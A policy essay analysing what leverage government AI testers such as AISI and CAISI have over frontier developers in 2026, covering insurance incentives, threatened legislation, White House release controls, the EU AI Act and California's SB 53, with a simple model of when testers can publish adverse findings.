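An insurer has reason to want a strict tester, because it may have to pay claims if a lenient one passes a dangerous model. Suppose it expects an untested model to have a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, and a model that has passed a good test to have a 1% chance. It could charge $5 million less a year to cover the tested model. That discount might not persuade a large developer to agree to testing, but it might agree if insurers refused to cover untested models. Insurers would first need evidence that tests reduce claims, and even then they would care only about harms that lead to claims.

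### Help that developers want

Expertise is the one source of leverage that a tester owns. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find problems such as jailbreaks. AISI's help with safeguards and government testers' ability to use secret information give developers something they cannot easily produce themselves. This help is part of B in the inequality, the benefit of taking part, and a developer that has come to rely on it will also lose more by refusing.

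A tester such as AISI cannot easily threaten to withhold this help, because keeping a serious flaw from the developer would put the public at greater risk. The help may persuade a company to open its models to testers, but it does little to protect the testers' right to report what they find.

### The threat of a law

A developer may cooperate voluntarily to avoid being compelled. The strength of this motive depends on how much its own refusal would change the chance of a law:

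R = (chance of a law if it refuses − chance if it cooperates) × cost of the law.

Suppose a mandatory testing law would cost a developer 20 units, and the developer's refusal to give access would raise the chance of such a law from 30% to 40%. Then R is 2, and the ceiling rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the law is almost certain already, and refusal raises its chance only from 90% to 92%, R is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.22. The threat of a law is therefore strongest while legislators are undecided and paying attention to how companies behave.

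In mid-September 2026, American senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

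On 29 September, the day that story appeared, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a request that a single objection defeats. The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

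Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and argued that federal standards should also address the growing patchwork of state laws. The Senate never voted, so his objection is not evidence that most senators opposed mandatory testing. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, argued for it in a newspaper article the same day.

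Meanwhile, the leaders of six companies were signing a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
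- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

A company could have all four without giving a government tester access to any model. It could also avoid a strict auditor if it chose its own. The accord was still useful to opponents of a law. Roll Call reports that Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" that day but did not commit to any legislation. A threat of legislation can thus produce a promise that makes legislators less likely to pass a law, although the Senate talks had stalled before the signing.

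The threat returned within about two months. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in early December for a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The White House task force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such a deadline helps outsiders identify a company that missed it, provided someone publishes which companies have complied. But any of the three bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump had said at the signing of the accord that AI firms should police themselves.

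British ministers have weakened their threat to legislate by repeating it without acting. After Labour took office in 2024, the technology secretary told companies to expect an AI bill that would also have made AISI more independent of ministers, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In October 2025 a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. The government replied, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* records, that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. When Narayan promised legislation in October 2026, developers had good reason to doubt that it would come soon.

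### The White House's control over releases

In the summer of 2026, the White House put the strongest pressure on American developers, and it did so without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered even foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use.

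Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request. O'Brien put the number of approved customers at roughly 20. OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

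The controls seemed to become more permanent in July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, cited anonymous sources who said the White House now decided which companies could use new models. One source said future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. The White House would exercise this control through Gold Eagle, a new programme for finding and fixing security flaws with private companies. Constantin's account draws on the same CNBC story, so it is not independent confirmation.

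A White House official told CNBC that all engagement was "voluntary" and that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. That may have been legally true, but any developer asked to cooperate in July would have known that Anthropic had just lost every customer for two of its best models. Insurance Journal (2026) had concluded in June that the administration was creating the licensing regime that its own executive order had disclaimed.

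The August testing framework was also formally voluntary. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), people familiar with the unpublished document said it asked for models as close to launch as possible and apparently left out open-weight ones. It also reportedly limited how much a developer's own staff could use a model during the review. This limit could make cooperation much more burdensome for a company that uses unreleased models in its research. If this limit raised C from 2 to 4, with R at zero, the ceiling on adverse publication would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

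### Dependence on politicians

Executive pressure on developers can make a tester more independent of them. If no company dares to refuse the White House, officials at CAISSI don't need to soften a report to get access to the next model. But they may have to please the White House instead, because it can press developers to cooperate with one test and not another. In June the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing its capability reports, which no developer could have done.

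Unpredictable sanctions can also make honest findings more damaging. The June ban, for example, followed concerns about Anthropic's safeguards. But according to O'Brien, the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models did not also present. After seeing this, a developer could reasonably fear that a government tester's report on a moderate flaw would lead to a ban. If the government raised R to 6 but this fear doubled H to 40, the ceiling would be 10/40, or 0.25, only slightly higher than with no pressure.

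The White House's power over developers did not help AISI and briefly caused it to lose access. Private evaluators may also become more dependent on governments, since RUSI reports that some have begun directing their work towards national security bodies.

In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risks. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a statement from Warner's office, called the administration's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models haphazard. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Placing it there would not be enough by itself, because CAISI is already part of a civilian department. The tester would also need published criteria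 and the right to report its findings without White House approval.

Executive pressure therefore mostly replaces dependence on developers with dependence on politicians. This may help a tester get access, but it makes publishing the findings harder. A developer usually objects to bad news about its own models, while a president might object to bad news about any American company, or want bad news about a company that had fallen out of favour.

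### What legal powers secure

A law can make the penalty for refusing access predictable and apply it to every developer. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, examine a model through its interface or source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

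The cost to a developer of refusing access varies widely among the American proposals. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises another of Warner's bills, which would fine a developer at least $100,000 for each day that its model remained available without the required access, or at least $36.5 million over a year. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, about 41 times that annual minimum.

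| Measure | Access to models | Cost of refusing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | None in the order | In force |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA gets the weights at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | A new board gets access at least 45 days before release | Depends on the board's enforceable standards | Blocked in the Senate |
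| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models, chiefly those on the European market | Fines and restrictions on sale | In force |
| California's SB 53 | None, but developers must disclose their safety practices | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | In force |

The European powers do not guarantee the access that AISI gets from a cooperative developer. They apply mainly to models already on the market, so the Commission has a weaker claim to access models still in development. A developer could also postpone its European launch.

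*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that California's 2025 law SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices so that government bodies can check it. This disclosure gives a tester a specific claim to examine. If a company has published a promise to test every model for biological risks, for example, an outsider can ask for the result.

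California does not yet have enough people or methods to check such claims. *Trust but Verify* says that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies to cover and how detailed their safety plans should be. Employers are competing for people with the needed expertise, including the report's own contributors. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's Office of Emergency Services.

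Even with a strong law, testers still need the developer's help. Suppose a law guaranteed access for 45 days, or about 32 working days. A reluctant developer could comply while providing poor documentation and taking five working days to answer each question. If the tester needed four answers, one after another, it would lose 20 of its 32 working days. A helpful engineer might answer all four in an afternoon. The law could set deadlines for replies, but it would be hard to make engineers volunteer useful information, such as that an early version of the model behaved strangely.

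A regulator can demand a model only once it knows the model exists, while a cooperative developer might warn a tester months ahead that it expects a new model to be much better at hacking. The tester can then build harder tests before the model arrives.

### Making early access matter less

A tester is also harder to intimidate if it has other valuable work. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that, besides testing unreleased models, AISI should support Britain's AI assurance industry (the firms that check AI systems for customers) and lead research on difficult problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. The government thinks the assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

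Having other useful work for staff would change the tester's incentives more than the developer's. Suppose publishing a harsh report would do 1.5 units of good but carry a 20% risk of losing early access. If that access were worth 10 units, the expected loss would be 2, and a cautious director would hold the report back. If staff could switch to other work worth 5 units after losing access, the expected loss would fall to 1, and the director could publish.

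Part of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal would also raise R. They suggest that AISI help define the assurance that government buyers need, especially for critical national infrastructure, and that the UK's accreditation service certify firms able to provide it. A developer that refused to let any certified firm examine its model could then lose those sales. But it could still refuse AISI and hire a certified firm instead, so the rules would need to reserve some tests for the government.

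The assurance industry could create a new conflict of interest. If ministers judged AISI by the industry's growth, the institute might hesitate to criticise firms it was supposed to promote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. The new work also depends partly on testing the newest models, which probably helps AISI attract good researchers and keep its methods up to date. The proposal would make a temporary loss of access much less damaging, but AISI would still need access to find the flaws in an unreleased closed model.

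### Could threats end goodwill before a law passes?

A developer that expects a law may become less helpful before it passes. Its lawyers might advise it to share nothing until it must, because any flaw it reveals now could help legislators argue for stricter rules. In the inequality, the threat of a law would then raise both R and H. If R rose from 4 to 6 and H from 20 to 30, the ceiling, R/H, would stay at 0.2.

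The past two years give this objection only limited support. Developers gave testers more access while California was passing SB 53 and British ministers were discussing a bill. This is weak evidence, since SB 53 did not require access to models and the British bill was repeatedly delayed. But the events of June 2026 suggest that companies may fear unpredictable demands more than rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration's proposed vetting system had left some in the industry longing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

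A government can lower the risk by promising not to penalise developers for flaws they disclose before a law takes effect. It can also leave the threats to ministers, so testers can keep a working relationship with developers' staff. Narayan and AISI divided the roles this way in October 2026, but developers know both belong to the same department and may not take the distinction very seriously. OpenAI, at least, kept cooperating with AISI afterwards.
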